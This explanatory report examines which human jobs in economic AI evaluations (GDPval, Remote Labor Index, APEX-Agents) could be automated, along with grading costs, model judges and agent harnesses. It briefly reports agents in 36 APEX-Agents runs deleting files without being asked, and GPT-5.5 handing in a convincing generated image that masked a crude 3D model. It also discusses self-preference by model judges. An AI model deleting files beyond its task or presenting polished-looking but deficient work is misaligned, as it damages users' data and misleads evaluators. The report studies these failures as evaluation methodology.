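# Automating the human work in evaluations of AI on economically valuable tasks

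## What these evaluations measure and which parts of them people do

Economic evaluations of artificial intelligence test AI systems on work that employers and clients pay people to do, such as building a valuation spreadsheet, reviewing a contract or animating a product demonstration. Older tests of AI mostly resemble exams with answer keys, so a program can mark thousands of answers in seconds. For work such as a nursing care plan or a slide deck, which has no answer key, someone has to set the assignment, check it, and do it once to show what a competent person produces. Someone who knows the trade then has to open the AI system's file and decide whether it is any good. The organisations that run these evaluations have paid for thousands of hours of this labour, and agents, programs and language models can now do part of it.

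The basic unit of these evaluations is the economic evaluation task, a piece of paid professional work that an evaluator gives to an AI system, along with its brief and files, to measure what the system can do.

### One task from brief to grade

OpenAI published an evaluation called *GDPval* in September 2025, and its conference poster reproduces one of the tasks. The AI system is asked to act as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club's secondary membership, the "hale club", lets new or prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home, and the concierges handle the reservations. The task is to write the team's standard operating procedure for those reservations as a PDF suitable for print and screen, with screenshots and the club's branding. The brief comes with two Word files, one containing the steps and the other the screenshots.

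A professional from the occupation wrote this brief and made a finished PDF. In these evaluations, a deliverable is the file or answer handed in at the end of a task, and the professional's PDF is the reference deliverable. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of review before a task enters the set. A generalist checks that the task meets the project's requirements. A reviewer from the same occupation checks that it resembles the real job and that a colleague could do it with the material supplied. A third expert then sends it back to the writer for revision until it is good enough.

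Next the evaluator gives the brief and the two files to an AI system. A run is one attempt by one system at one task. A language model on its own only returns text, so the run takes place inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, files, limits and way of submitting work. For OpenAI's own models, the harness included web search, a code interpreter and many pre-installed libraries. The transcript is the step-by-step record of what the system did. The run produces a second PDF of the reservation procedure.

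In a pairwise comparison, a grader from the same occupation then opens the brief, the Word files and both PDFs, which aren't labeled as human or AI work. The grader decides which PDF is better or calls a tie, and writes down the reasons. The blinding is imperfect because OpenAI didn't change the style of the deliverables, and xAI's model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name.

The main alternative to comparing two deliverables is to grade each one against a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. Each criterion is either marked pass or fail or given points. A criterion for the concierge's PDF might require every step in the Word file to appear in the right order. When every criterion is essential, evaluators report an all-pass score, the share of runs in which the deliverable meets all of them.

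An automated grader is any program or model that scores deliverables without a person, and a model judge is an automated grader that is a language model. A judge panel is a group of model judges, usually from different developers, that share or pool the grading. To find out how often an automated grader is wrong, evaluators have experts grade some of the same runs, and these runs form the validation sample. One error to look for is self-preference, a model judge's tendency to favour work by itself or its own model family beyond what quality warrants. The natural comparison for an automated grader's agreement with experts is inter-rater agreement, which is how often two human graders give the same verdict on the same deliverable. On GDPval, human graders agree with each other 71 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agrees with the experts 66 per cent of the time.

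### Three evaluations

GDPval has 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public. They cover 44 occupations, from lawyers and pharmacists to film editors and order clerks, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Patwardhan and colleagues give the average time a human needs per task as 7 hours in their main text. For the public tasks, they give it as 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in their cost analysis and 9.49 hours in a summary table, which also gives a median of 5 hours. These figures are all based on the task writers' own estimates, which reviewers checked. The main score is the share of expert comparisons in which the AI deliverable beats or ties with the reference deliverable.

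The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects, 10 of them public, mostly by buying finished work from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. The most common types of work are video, 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design and audio. The freelancers reported a mean of 28.9 hours per project and a median of 11.5. Evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of AI deliverables that pass. People still do this grading because the developers thought automated graders could not yet handle such varied files.

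Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert contractors, created APEX-Agents. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 tasks, all public, divided equally between investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The tasks are set in 33 simulated workplaces, or "worlds", which have an average of 166 files each and applications such as mail, chat and spreadsheets. The experts who wrote the tasks estimated that they would take a person 1.82 hours on average. Some tasks have short instructions, such as one that asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using the share price implied by one file and the earnings in another. About 88 per cent of tasks call for a written answer and the rest for a new or edited file. Each task has a rubric of about four pass-or-fail criteria, a model judge marks each criterion separately, and the leaderboard shows the all-pass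 score.

All three measure the quality of a deliverable from a single, self-contained assignment. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, point out that none includes a client who changes the goal or comments on a draft. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the material a task needs, whereas the worlds of APEX-Agents contain unrelated projects and duplicate files. Brand and Burnham therefore expect AIs with high scores to be useful on isolated tasks, but do not take those scores to mean the automation of whole professions. An experiment by OpenAI supports their caution. GPT-5 did worse when the team cut the briefs to 42 per cent of their length, leaving out where to find data and how to approach the problem.

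### The jobs people do

People do six kinds of work in these evaluations. They write and review the tasks, do the tasks themselves to set a human baseline, operate the AI system, read transcripts, grade, and settle disputes.

Writing and reviewing tasks is the largest job before any model runs. OpenAI accepted about a tenth of the experts who applied, after an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Each task then went through five human reviews on average, or about 6,600 for the full set. OpenAI's models screened submissions for faults such as missing files or work too trivial to count, but the experts decided what to change. Mercor had teams of professionals take roles such as partner and associate and carry out an invented client project over 5 to 10 days. The emails, drafts and spreadsheets they produced became the files of a world, and experts then wrote tasks and rubrics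 around them. Mazeika and colleagues bought old projects from freelancers for $41 each on average, so they largely avoided the writing. They still had to review and anonymise the projects, and the set shrank from 550 projects to 240.

The human baseline in GDPval is the task writer's own work, and for most of the Remote Labor Index it is work a freelancer had already done for a paying client. Mercor had experts who had neither written nor reviewed its tasks do 96 of them from scratch. This exposed a minor fault in the prompt, rubric or metadata of 10 per cent of those tasks. The experts took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70 for the same tasks, so the estimates were about a quarter too high. The self-reported hours in the other two evaluations have not been tested this way.

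Operating the AI system can take anything from one command to weeks of manual work in a web interface. Vidgen and colleagues ran eight models on every task eight times, for 30,720 runs in all, using Mercor's open-source harness, Archipelago. OpenAI ran its own models through an API but used the consumer web interfaces for Claude, Gemini and Grok, because the web interfaces handled files better. With three runs for each of 220 tasks, somebody has to upload the files and collect the results in 660 sessions per model.

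Whoever operates the system also chooses the harness, and this choice can change the score. GPT-5 completed 1.7 per cent of the Remote Labor Index with a command-line harness and 0.8 per cent with one in which it used a desktop through mouse and keyboard, though the difference is only about two of the 240 projects. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports APEX-Agents scores from another harness, with each provider's default reasoning effort and an older snapshot of the tools, and says they are not directly comparable with the public leaderboard.

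Transcripts show how a model produced a deliverable and whether the model or the set-up caused a failure. In the APEX-Agents transcripts, agents still working after 250 steps were usually stuck in a loop, so Mercor stops runs at that point and marks them as failures. The transcripts also revealed 36 runs in which an agent deleted files without being asked to, which a grader looking only at the answer could miss.

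Grading has to be repeated for every new system. Before grading, evaluators for the Remote Labor Index study videos and written instructions. These tell them to judge as a reasonable client would and to overlook small flaws in the AI's deliverable if the freelancer's work has them too. Even when a model judge does the routine grading, people grade a sample to check its accuracy. For APEX-Agents, experts graded 747 criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts.

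The last job is needed because graders disagree. OpenAI asked other experts to rate how serious GPT-5's failures were in comparisons it had lost, and in about 23 per cent of these ratings the expert thought GPT-5's deliverable was the better one. Mazeika and colleagues settle disagreements by majority vote. They also audited every AI deliverable that the evaluators had passed, which was feasible because there were so few, and found no wrongful rejections when they rechecked 50 randomly chosen projects.

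### What it costs to grade one model

Writing tasks and setting a baseline are mostly one-off expenses. Grading is not, and for GDPval the size of the bill follows from the design. Patwardhan and colleagues took three runs of each model on each of the 220 public tasks and had three experts grade every deliverable:

220 tasks × 3 runs × 3 graders = 1,980 comparisons.

Each comparison took over an hour on average, so evaluating one model takes roughly 2,000 expert hours, or about a year of full-time work. The public set has five tasks for each of 44 occupations, and each deliverable needs three graders from the right occupation, so the evaluator needs at least 132 people. Paying them OpenAI's minimum rate of $40 an hour would cost about $79,000. Running the model costs far less than grading its work. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5 produced a deliverable for less than a dollar, while an expert's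 first review of one took 109 minutes and cost $86 at median wages.

Ranking several deliverables in one sitting takes fewer hours per comparison because the grader reads the brief and its files only once. OpenAI's graders ranked "two or more unlabeled work deliverables" at a time. Suppose reading the brief, its files and the reference deliverable takes 40 minutes, and each AI deliverable takes another 25. Three comparisons then take 195 minutes separately or 115 minutes together, which would reduce the whole evaluation from about 2,150 hours to about 1,270. If the three deliverables come from different systems, the ranking also compares those systems with one another without extra reading. However, a grader who misreads the brief makes three verdicts unreliable instead of one. OpenAI's average of over an hour may already include some of this time saving, so 2,000 hours is a rough figure.

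The Remote Labor Index takes far less time to grade, although its projects are longer. Each evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average, so three evaluations for each of 240 projects take about 137 hours per system. Much of the difference is due to the poor quality of the work. Evaluators may stop at the first fatal flaw, and in 2025 they often found one quickly, such as a corrupt file or an eight-second video when the brief specified eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expect the time per project to rise as the deliverables improve.

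Evaluators can save money by grading less, but the scores become less precise. With one run and one grader per task, GDPval would need only 220 comparisons per model, but a win rate near 50 per cent would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points either way. That is larger than the 3.8-point gap between GPT-5's win rate of 39.0 per cent and that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Brand and Burnham note that neither OpenAI nor the team behind the Remote Labor Index states how many people judged each deliverable in evaluations after the original papers, which makes the precision of those later scores hard to assess.

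At these prices, an organisation tests few models and does so rarely. OpenAI's first round covered seven models, which comes to 13,860 comparisons by the same arithmetic. That count excludes any experiments with different prompts or levels of reasoning effort. Every new model needs another round, and results go out of date quickly. The best rate of wins and ties on GDPval rose from 47.6 per cent in the original paper to 74 per cent by February 2026.

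Cost also limits who can do the testing. Few organisations can recruit graders in 44 occupations, and OpenAI, which did so for GDPval, develops several of the models under test. Patwardhan and colleagues list the expense among the limitations of their work and give it as their reason for releasing an automated grader. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says that this grader is less reliable than experts and does not replace them. Outsiders have had to use automated graders too. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs its own version of GDPval on the public tasks with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. It compares AI deliverables only with one another, so its results rank the systems but cannot show how often any of them matches a professional.

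## Deciding which evaluation work to automate first

Grading is the obvious place to save money, because it is the large expense that recurs with every new model. But a single grade usually combines several checks, and some are much easier to automate than others. For the golf club's reservation procedure, a line of code can confirm that the deliverable is a PDF. A person or a model has to read the document to confirm that it includes every step, and has to look at the pages to judge whether they are good enough to print. For most professional work, software can't grade the whole task, so it makes more sense to split the grade into checks and sort them by how easily each can be automated.

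### Five questions about each check

The evaluator can ask these questions about each check, in this order:

1. Can a program read the end state? The end state is what the work leaves behind, such as a file, a database record or a sent email. If a program can look up what the check is about, the evaluator writes code for it and the sorting stops here.
2. Is there one right answer? If the task writer can state the answer before any AI system attempts the task, code can compare the two, with some allowance for rounding. The sorting stops here too.
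3. Can an expert write down the criteria in advance? If so, the check goes into a rubric. If not, it becomes a pairwise comparison.
4. Does the grader have to see, hear or operate the deliverable? If so, a person does the grading until a trial shows that a model judge notices the same things in the same files.
5. Do experts agree with one another? If they do, a model judge can take over the rubric or the comparison, because there is a settled verdict to test it against. If they don't, several people grade each deliverable and the evaluator reports how they split.

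Code comes first because it is cheap and repeatable, and outsiders can read exactly what it tests.

The hardest of these things to judge is whether criteria can be written down. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation that Upwork built from 322 simple jobs its clients had posted and paid for. Freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, and Upwork told them to make every criterion objective and verifiable in a minute or two. Its instructions give "Must contain between 90-120 words" as a good criterion and "Analysis is thorough and insightful" as a poor one.

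Criteria can meet that standard and still accept inadequate work. Mazeika and colleagues tried a separate rubric for each project of the Remote Labor Index and found that a deliverable, especially in design, could satisfy its rubric and still fall short of professional standards. An evaluator can test for this before launch by asking an expert to find a deliverable that meets every criterion but that a client would refuse. If the expert can do this easily, and no extra criterion would rule the deliverable out, the check is better done by comparison than by criteria.

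Agreement between experts depends on what the evaluator asks them. Graders for the Remote Labor Index agree 94 per cent of the time on whether a client would accept a deliverable, but only 57 per cent of the time on which of two AI deliverables is better, when they can also call a tie. An evaluator therefore has to measure agreement on the exact question the model judge will answer.

### Six tasks sorted

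The table below applies the questions to six tasks. The price-to-earnings ratio comes from APEX-Agents and the reservation procedure from GDPval. The advertisement and the ring are projects in the Remote Labor Index. The list of advantages and disadvantages follows a rule from a job post on Upwork. The contact list is a sample job that Upwork published with its results, as described in *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, an article in the trade publication People Managing People.

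| Task | Code | Model judge | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-to-earnings ratio from two files | The number | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| Spreadsheet of US app companies with two to four marketing contacts each | Nine named columns, number of contacts | Whether the contacts are real and in marketing, if the judge can search the web | A sample of the contacts |
| Six advantages and three disadvantages, each under 42 characters | Counts and lengths | Comparison of the wording, if experts agree on it | The wording, if they don't |
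| Reservation procedure as a PDF | File type | Rubric: every step present and in order | Layout and branding |
| Animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a tree-care company | Length, whether the file opens | Nothing until a trial supports it | Drawing, movement, match with the voiceover |
| Engagement ring redesigned for a new stone, as a 3D model with renders | Files present and readable | Nothing until a trial supports it | Shape of the model, realism of the renders |

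The table doesn't show how many hours each transfer saves. Code that confirms the file type saves only seconds if a person still has to read the brief and open the PDF to judge its layout. Code saves more when it rejects hopeless deliverables before anyone looks at them. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, 17.6 per cent of AI deliverables had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. A program could have caught many of these, although they were probably also among the quickest for a person to reject. An evaluator should multiply the minutes saved per deliverable by the number of deliverables, and begin with checks that remove the need for a person altogether.

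Upwork's own evaluation is a good candidate by this measure. Freelancers graded every submission by hand, even though each criterion was supposed to be objective. If they kept to the limit of two minutes per criterion, a job with 20 criteria took at most 40 minutes, and the full set of 322 jobs took at most about 215 hours for each AI system. But Yi and colleagues did not measure how often two graders agree, so anyone automating this work would first need some jobs graded by two people.

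### Checkable work is not always easy work

Yi and colleagues' paper doesn't show whether AI systems do better on work with objective checks, because all the jobs it covers had objective criteria and there were none without them for comparison. People Managing People nonetheless concludes from Upwork's results that AI systems do best on work with such checks, and advises managers to give agents self-contained work that has one.

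The differences between categories do not fit the idea well either. On their own, the three agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, completed 53 to 68 per cent of the web, mobile and software jobs and 50 to 64 per cent of the data science jobs, which seems to support it. But they completed only 6 to 21 per cent of the administrative jobs, most of which were data entry and transcription, where errors are easy to define. They completed 8 to 25 per cent of the translation jobs, although Upwork's head of AI gives translation as an example of work that another model can verify. Some categories are very small (translation has 12 jobs, so each one moves the score by 8 points), and the agents had no web access. Without it, an agent could hardly have found marketing contacts for the spreadsheet in the table, a job that Upwork's evaluators marked as failed. None of this matters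 much for automating the grading, because a check that most AI systems fail is as useful as one they pass.

Upwork kept only objective checks, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics don't fully capture qualities such as taste, polish and communication. Rabinovich (2025) adds in *Upwork’s New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost*, the company's announcement of the results, that a project counted as complete may be worse than what a freelancer delivered. Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate of 51 per cent on writing jobs therefore means that about half the texts met their stated requirements, but it is unknown whether the clients would have liked them. The result also covers only simple jobs, which make up less than 6 per cent of the value of work on Upwork.

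### What GDPval's automated grader cannot grade

Work can also resist transfer because the grader lacks the right software. Patwardhan and colleagues marked 12 of GDPval's 220 public tasks as ungradable by their automated grader, a version of GPT-5 working in a sealed computing environment. They describe four limitations:

- The grader has no internet access, so it cannot grade tasks that depend on it, such as finding and downloading music.
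- It can run only Python. This ruled out three software development tasks that need other languages and extra downloads for proper testing.
- It lacks some fonts, so certain human deliverables look different to the grader from how they look on a computer that has them.
- Its transcription of speech is limited, and it struggles with sounds other than voices.

Better engineering could remove most of these obstacles. The three software tasks would pass the first question in the sorting procedure, because tests can show whether a program works. Before giving a check back to people, an evaluator should therefore find out whether it failed for lack of judgement or because a package wasn't installed.

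Missing fonts matter more than their place on the list suggests, because grading can go ahead without them and the professional's file can then look worse than it did to the professional. OpenAI's models are less exposed to this because they produced their deliverables with the same packages that the grader uses, so any resulting error would favour the AI system. The 66 per cent agreement between the automated grader and experts also leaves out the 12 excluded tasks and every case where the grader returned no valid score.

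### Why people still grade the Remote Labor Index

Most projects in the Remote Labor Index produce work that a grader has to watch, listen to or rotate on a screen. Mazeika and colleagues built a web platform that displays dozens of file formats, including CAD drawings, layered images and playable web games. The grader has at most about 20 minutes to study the project, the AI's deliverable and the freelancer's. The grader then chooses one of three verdicts and justifies it in writing: the AI deliverable would not be acceptable to a client, it is acceptable and satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does, or it is acceptable and better overall than the freelancer's. The second and third verdicts count towards the automation rate.

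Most AI deliverables fail, and the automation rate gives little information about which failures came close. Graders therefore also compare pairs of AI deliverables, using the freelancer's work as a reference. They judge which deliverable is closer to completing the project and which is higher quality, but the quality judgment counts only if both would be acceptable. Two people grade each pair, and a third joins only if they disagree, which saves labour while keeping the majority vote.

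Even human grading limits what the index can include. Mazeika and colleagues left out search engine optimisation because its results take time to appear, and desktop applications because their platform cannot display them.

Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives another reason for keeping human graders, besides the shortcomings of rubrics. Grading requires learning on the job, operating complicated software and studying several kinds of media at length, for example to decide whether an architectural plan is correct.

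The Center for AI Safety later tested this reasoning in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The paper describes an automated judge, an agent that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI system's work. The team set the judge's pass mark so that its overall pass rate on four earlier AI systems matched the 3.3 per cent that people had given them. It then ran the judge on two newer models. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people passed 6.25 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8 and 8.33 per cent.

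The judge still ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the human graders did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be an identical order). It could therefore help show which system is ahead, but not how much of the work any system can do. The pass mark also rested on little evidence. If the team used all 240 projects, only 32 of the four earlier systems' 960 deliverables were acceptable. Tuning a judge almost entirely on bad work gives it few examples from which to learn the difference between good work and work that merely looks good.

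One project shows what the judge can miss. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing image, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. To catch this, a grader has to open and inspect the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety points out that operating such software is one of the things AI agents are worst at, so the judge shares this weakness with the systems it grades.

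Meanwhile, people's verdicts have changed quickly. The top automation rate rose from 2.5 per cent at launch in October 2025 to 4.17 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6. By July 2026 Scale AI listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first, at 15.8 per cent, or 38 of the 240 projects. Part of this increase comes from changes in how the agents were run. At launch, each project had a budget of at most $30, and the desktop agent's sessions ended after an hour by default. For the newest results, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each deliverable and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety does not separate the effect of these changes from that of the models.

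Higher scores also make human grading more expensive, because good deliverables take longer to examine and each success needs an audit. The best system at launch had six successes, and Fable 5 has 38. As scores rise, the case for automating this work becomes stronger, but the existing automated judge becomes less accurate.

### Preparing tasks and measuring people

The same questions apply to work done before grading, such as screening draft tasks, which OpenAI's models did for GDPval. Code could find missing files. A model is suited to checking whether a task is too trivial, belongs to another occupation or isn't mainly computer work, because those checks take written criteria and some reading. OpenAI's models could only make suggestions, not change the tasks.

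Having a model screen tasks for faults is a safe place to start because a false alarm wastes only a few minutes of an expert's time, and human reviewers can still catch a fault that the model misses. If they miss it too, it can spoil the task for every AI system that attempts it. The benefit disappears if reviewers trust the screening and stop looking. Upwork used a similar sequence for an earlier evaluation. *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces* (Terzolo, Liu et al., 2025) describes an agent that judged whether each job was feasible before people validated a smaller set by hand.

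OpenAI gave a model more independence in choosing GDPval's occupations. GPT-4o labelled each occupation's tasks, as listed in a US government database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60 per cent of its tasks, weighted by measures such as importance and frequency, were digital. The team checked the overall pattern against an established economic classification of work. A single wrong label does little harm because each occupation's percentage combines many labels.

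Models can also sort the comments people leave. Yi and colleagues grouped their rubric criteria by meaning and had GPT-5 describe each group, to see which kinds of requirement the agents failed most often. Mistakes in this sorting distort the explanation of a score but don't change the score.

The human baseline is harder to automate because a person has to do the work. GDPval's completion times are what the experts remembered or estimated, but OpenAI's monitoring software recorded how long graders spent on a deliverable. The same kind of software could time people doing the tasks, though someone would still have to pay for those hours.

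How much effort to put into measuring human completion times precisely depends on what the times are for. On GDPval, AI systems win less often as the human completion time rises, so the times help describe what the systems can do. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stay flat or rise slightly with longer projects. More precise times would add little to a score that only counts acceptable deliverables.

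### Judgements that matter because people make them

Most reasons for keeping people in an evaluation would disappear if automated graders were accurate enough. The exception is the view that some judgements are valuable because people make them. On this view, a client's acceptance of a logo is part of what the designer was hired to obtain, and not just a measurement of the image, so even a perfect prediction of the client's decision would not replace it.

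This objection to automated grading is weaker than it seems, because an evaluation usually needs only a prediction of the human judgement. The graders of the Remote Labor Index are not the original clients, and their instructions tell them to imagine a reasonable one, so the judgement that supposedly matters, the client's own, is already missing from the measurement. If a model could predict a reasonable client's judgement as well as the graders do, replacing them would lose nothing the index measures. The evaluator could then afford more runs, which would make the scores more precise. The objection is weaker still for work such as counting columns or checking a ratio, where nobody values the human verdict for its own sake.

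People are still needed to set the standard for acceptable work and to notice when it changes, but this requires far fewer verdicts than grading every run. "Acceptable to a client" means whatever clients accept, and their tastes can change. If they grow tired of a style that AI systems produce in bulk, a judge tuned on last year's verdicts will keep approving it. The Center for AI Safety's judge drifted from human standards within one generation of models, and the team found out only because people had also graded the new deliverables.

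The people who make the broader case for human judgement sometimes have a stake in it. Rabinovich told People Managing People that more than 90 per cent of the work on Upwork is qualitative and that checking such work reliably is largely unsolved. He also expects AI agents to hire people to check their output, which would be new business for his company. The failure of the Remote Labor Index's automated judge is better evidence that the problem is unsolved, because the team that built it wanted it to work.

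## Having agents carry out the tasks and checking that the runs are valid

Operating the AI system is the easiest human job to automate, because it requires no judgement of quality. A person running a task by hand pastes the brief into a chat window, attaches the files, and saves the reply under a name the graders will recognise. A harness does the same in code. It copies the files into a workspace, sends the brief to the model, runs the commands the model returns, and saves the deliverable with a transcript. One person can start hundreds of runs this way and collect the results the next day.

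The harness also sets in advance what an operator would have decided during the run, such as how long to wait and whether to try again after an error. These settings can change the score. Because nobody is watching when something breaks, the evaluator has to check afterwards that a low score didn't come from a broken tool, or a high one from an answer the agent found online.

### One run in Stirrup

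Artificial Analysis open-sourced its harness, Stirrup, in December 2025 and uses it to run its own version of GDPval. The company argues in its launch post, *Stirrup* (2025), that rigid workflows make models perform worse, so the harness gives the model tools and lets it choose its own steps. The settings below come from the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

If an agent did the golf club's reservation procedure task in Stirrup, the run would begin with a new sandbox, which is an isolated Linux machine. Every task gets its own sandbox, so an agent can't find files left over from another run. Stirrup would copy the two Word files into the sandbox, which already contains hundreds of software packages, including LibreOffice and a typesetting system. Artificial Analysis started with the list of packages that OpenAI published for GDPval and added to it.

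Stirrup then sends the model the brief, the location of the files and some instructions. The model can't ask anyone a question, so it has to make reasonable assumptions and record them. It has six tools:

- search the web
- open a web page
- look at an image (only for models that accept images)
- run commands in the sandbox
- finish
- abandon the task

The model does most of the work by running commands. For the golf club task, it might extract the text and screenshots from the Word files, write a short program that lays out the PDF, and view the pages as images to check whether the screenshots fit.

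Each reply from the model, together with any tools it calls, counts as one turn. Stirrup carries out the commands, returns their output and requests the next reply until the model calls the finish tool or runs out of turns, according to the software's documentation, Artificial Analysis' *Stirrup*. The limit for GDPval is 250 turns. The default in the code is only 30, according to Artificial Analysis' *Agent* reference page, so an evaluator who installs Stirrup without changing the setting could cut off long tasks early. By default, Stirrup warns the model when 20 turns remain. It also stops any single command after 10 minutes.

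The record of a long run may not fit in the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can process at once. When a turn takes the conversation past 70 per cent of the window, Stirrup has the model write a summary of the finished work, the current files and the remaining steps. It then removes the earlier turns and continues with the brief and the summary. If the model leaves an instruction from the Word file out of its summary, it has to open the file again to recover it. Stirrup keeps the removed messages in its history, so a person reading the transcript later can see which messages the model no longer had.

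The model submits its work by calling the finish tool with a short summary and the paths of the files. If it never calls the tool, it fails the task, even if it has made a perfect PDF. The model can call the abandon tool if a task appears impossible, for example because an input is missing, but the instructions forbid using it just because the task is hard. An abandoned run with a stated reason is more informative to the evaluator than an empty file, because the reason sometimes points to a fault in the task.

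Harnesses can be stricter than people about what counts as submitted. Artificial Analysis also runs a set of legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. In these tasks, a deliverable with a nearly correct filename, such as "memo_final.docx" instead of "memo.docx", counts as missing, although a human grader would have opened it. Abandoned tasks, unreadable files and runs that reach the turn limit all score zero.

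### Retries and the failures people still review

How the harness handles an error depends on where it occurred. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model receives the error message and has to deal with it. If the model's provider doesn't respond, Artificial Analysis retries the request up to 30 times, because the model didn't cause the failure. A person reviews every question that fails all 30 attempts, and the company doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures. It makes an exception when every available API for a proprietary model blocks a particular question. This may lower the model's score slightly, but Artificial Analysis considers the effect immaterial.

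A run can also stop because the evaluator's machine crashes. Stirrup can save the conversation and files and later resume from that point, which avoids paying for the same turns twice. By default, it deletes the saved copy after a successful run, so evaluators who plan to inspect successful runs need to change this setting before starting.

Some of the operator's work shifts to preparing the files. Several Microsoft Office files in GDPval had missing or faulty metadata that stopped LibreOffice from opening them, so Artificial Analysis repaired the metadata without changing the contents. Someone working in Microsoft Office might never have noticed the fault, but an agent in a Linux sandbox could have failed the task because of it.

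### Sampling Claude through a chat window

OpenAI originally tested Claude on GDPval through the consumer website, so those tests had none of this machinery. Brand and Burnham think this was reasonable, since it matches what a user of the website would get. But Anthropic controls the website's tools, hidden instructions and limits, and can change them between sessions. OpenAI ran its own models through an API, so the published comparison between GPT-5 and Claude reflects differences in set-up as well as differences between the models.

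Stirrup gives every model nearly the same tools, so differences in score depend more on the models. But a model may work better in its developer's own product. Brand and Burnham suggest that the coding agents Codex and Claude Code might have scored higher on GDPval than the set-ups OpenAI used. Evaluators should test the product if they want to know what a subscriber can get done today, and use the same harness for every model if they want to compare models.

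An API doesn't guarantee a fixed model either. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that ran nine models on nine existing tests of agents, in areas such as coding, web navigation and customer service. It reports that some providers replace the model behind an API address without notice, and that one reseller could serve differently compressed versions of a model under the same name. A run's records should therefore include the model's name, the provider and the date.

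In the same project, Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 each, and reduced the time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. However, they had to repair the software along the way. A library that connects to different models didn't support GPT-5's reasoning at first, and OpenAI removed an API option that several harnesses relied on. Some harnesses failed without an error message, which made the models look worse than they were. Before the team built shared software, adding a single test could take one person a week.

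### Running GDPval in Inspect

Most evaluators can start from an existing harness. The UK government's AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework whose collection of ready-made tests includes the 220 public tasks from Patwardhan and colleagues' GDPval. One command runs a model on all of them and saves the deliverables in a folder. Inspect can also upload the folder to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Someone then has to fill in a form on OpenAI's website to request grades from its automated grader.

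The developers of Inspect's version could not copy OpenAI's set-up exactly. Inspect doesn't support OpenAI's code interpreter, so the model runs commands and Python programs in a local sandbox instead. Two database packages from OpenAI's list would not install, so the developers left them out. The sandbox can take 10 minutes to build, but Inspect by default waits only two minutes for one to start. Evaluators who don't build it beforehand could get many errors that have nothing to do with the model.

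The developers tested their version on GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting and sent the deliverables to OpenAI. The automated grader scored 219 of the 220 tasks three times each and gave an average of 47.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of 6.2 points. The run for the remaining task had failed because OpenAI's API took more than an hour to respond.

This result is higher than those on OpenAI's leaderboard, which lists 31.9 per cent for wins alone and 34.6 per cent for wins and ties. Even the bottom of the replication's range, 41.1 per cent, is well above both. The harness may have helped the model, but the graders also differed. An automated grader scored the replication, while human experts graded GDPval's main results. Having experts grade a sample of the Inspect deliverables could show which change mattered. If they also gave about 47 per cent, the runs would probably explain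 the difference, and if they gave about 35 per cent, the grader would. Until someone does this, the replication shows that outsiders can run GDPval cheaply, but not that they can reproduce its scores.

### How a harness changes the score

Limits on time and software are the most obvious cause of misleadingly low scores. The Remote Labor Index, for example, originally had a one-hour limit, and Brand and Burnham point out that the agents' machines also had little relevant software installed. The desktop harness ran on Linux, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents had to use free alternatives. The command-line harness supplied other AI models for making images, video and sound. If an agent made a video with Google's Veo 3 Preview, any garbled text in it counted against the agent.

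These limits probably weren't the main reason for the low scores in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 completed only about 4 per cent of the projects, even after the developers had extended the time limit and added software. A poor harness understates a model's ability more when the model is good enough to use a better one, so evaluators need to revisit their limits as models improve.

Too many tools can also hinder an agent. Mercor's harness for APEX-Agents has 79 tools, including one for editing the footer of a document. Many only wrap Python libraries that models already know how to use for Word and PowerPoint files. The agent has to learn the new commands and manage which tools are loaded. Brand and Burnham suspect that models would do better in a harness built around writing code, though they didn't test this.

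Artificial Analysis runs its own version of APEX-Agents, which differs from Mercor's in several ways. Its agents stop after 200 turns instead of 250. If a tool returns a very long output, the agent sees only the beginning and the end. The company also left out 28 of the 480 tasks because two of the simulated workplaces depend on outside services. Any of these changes could explain a difference of a few points between the two leaderboards.

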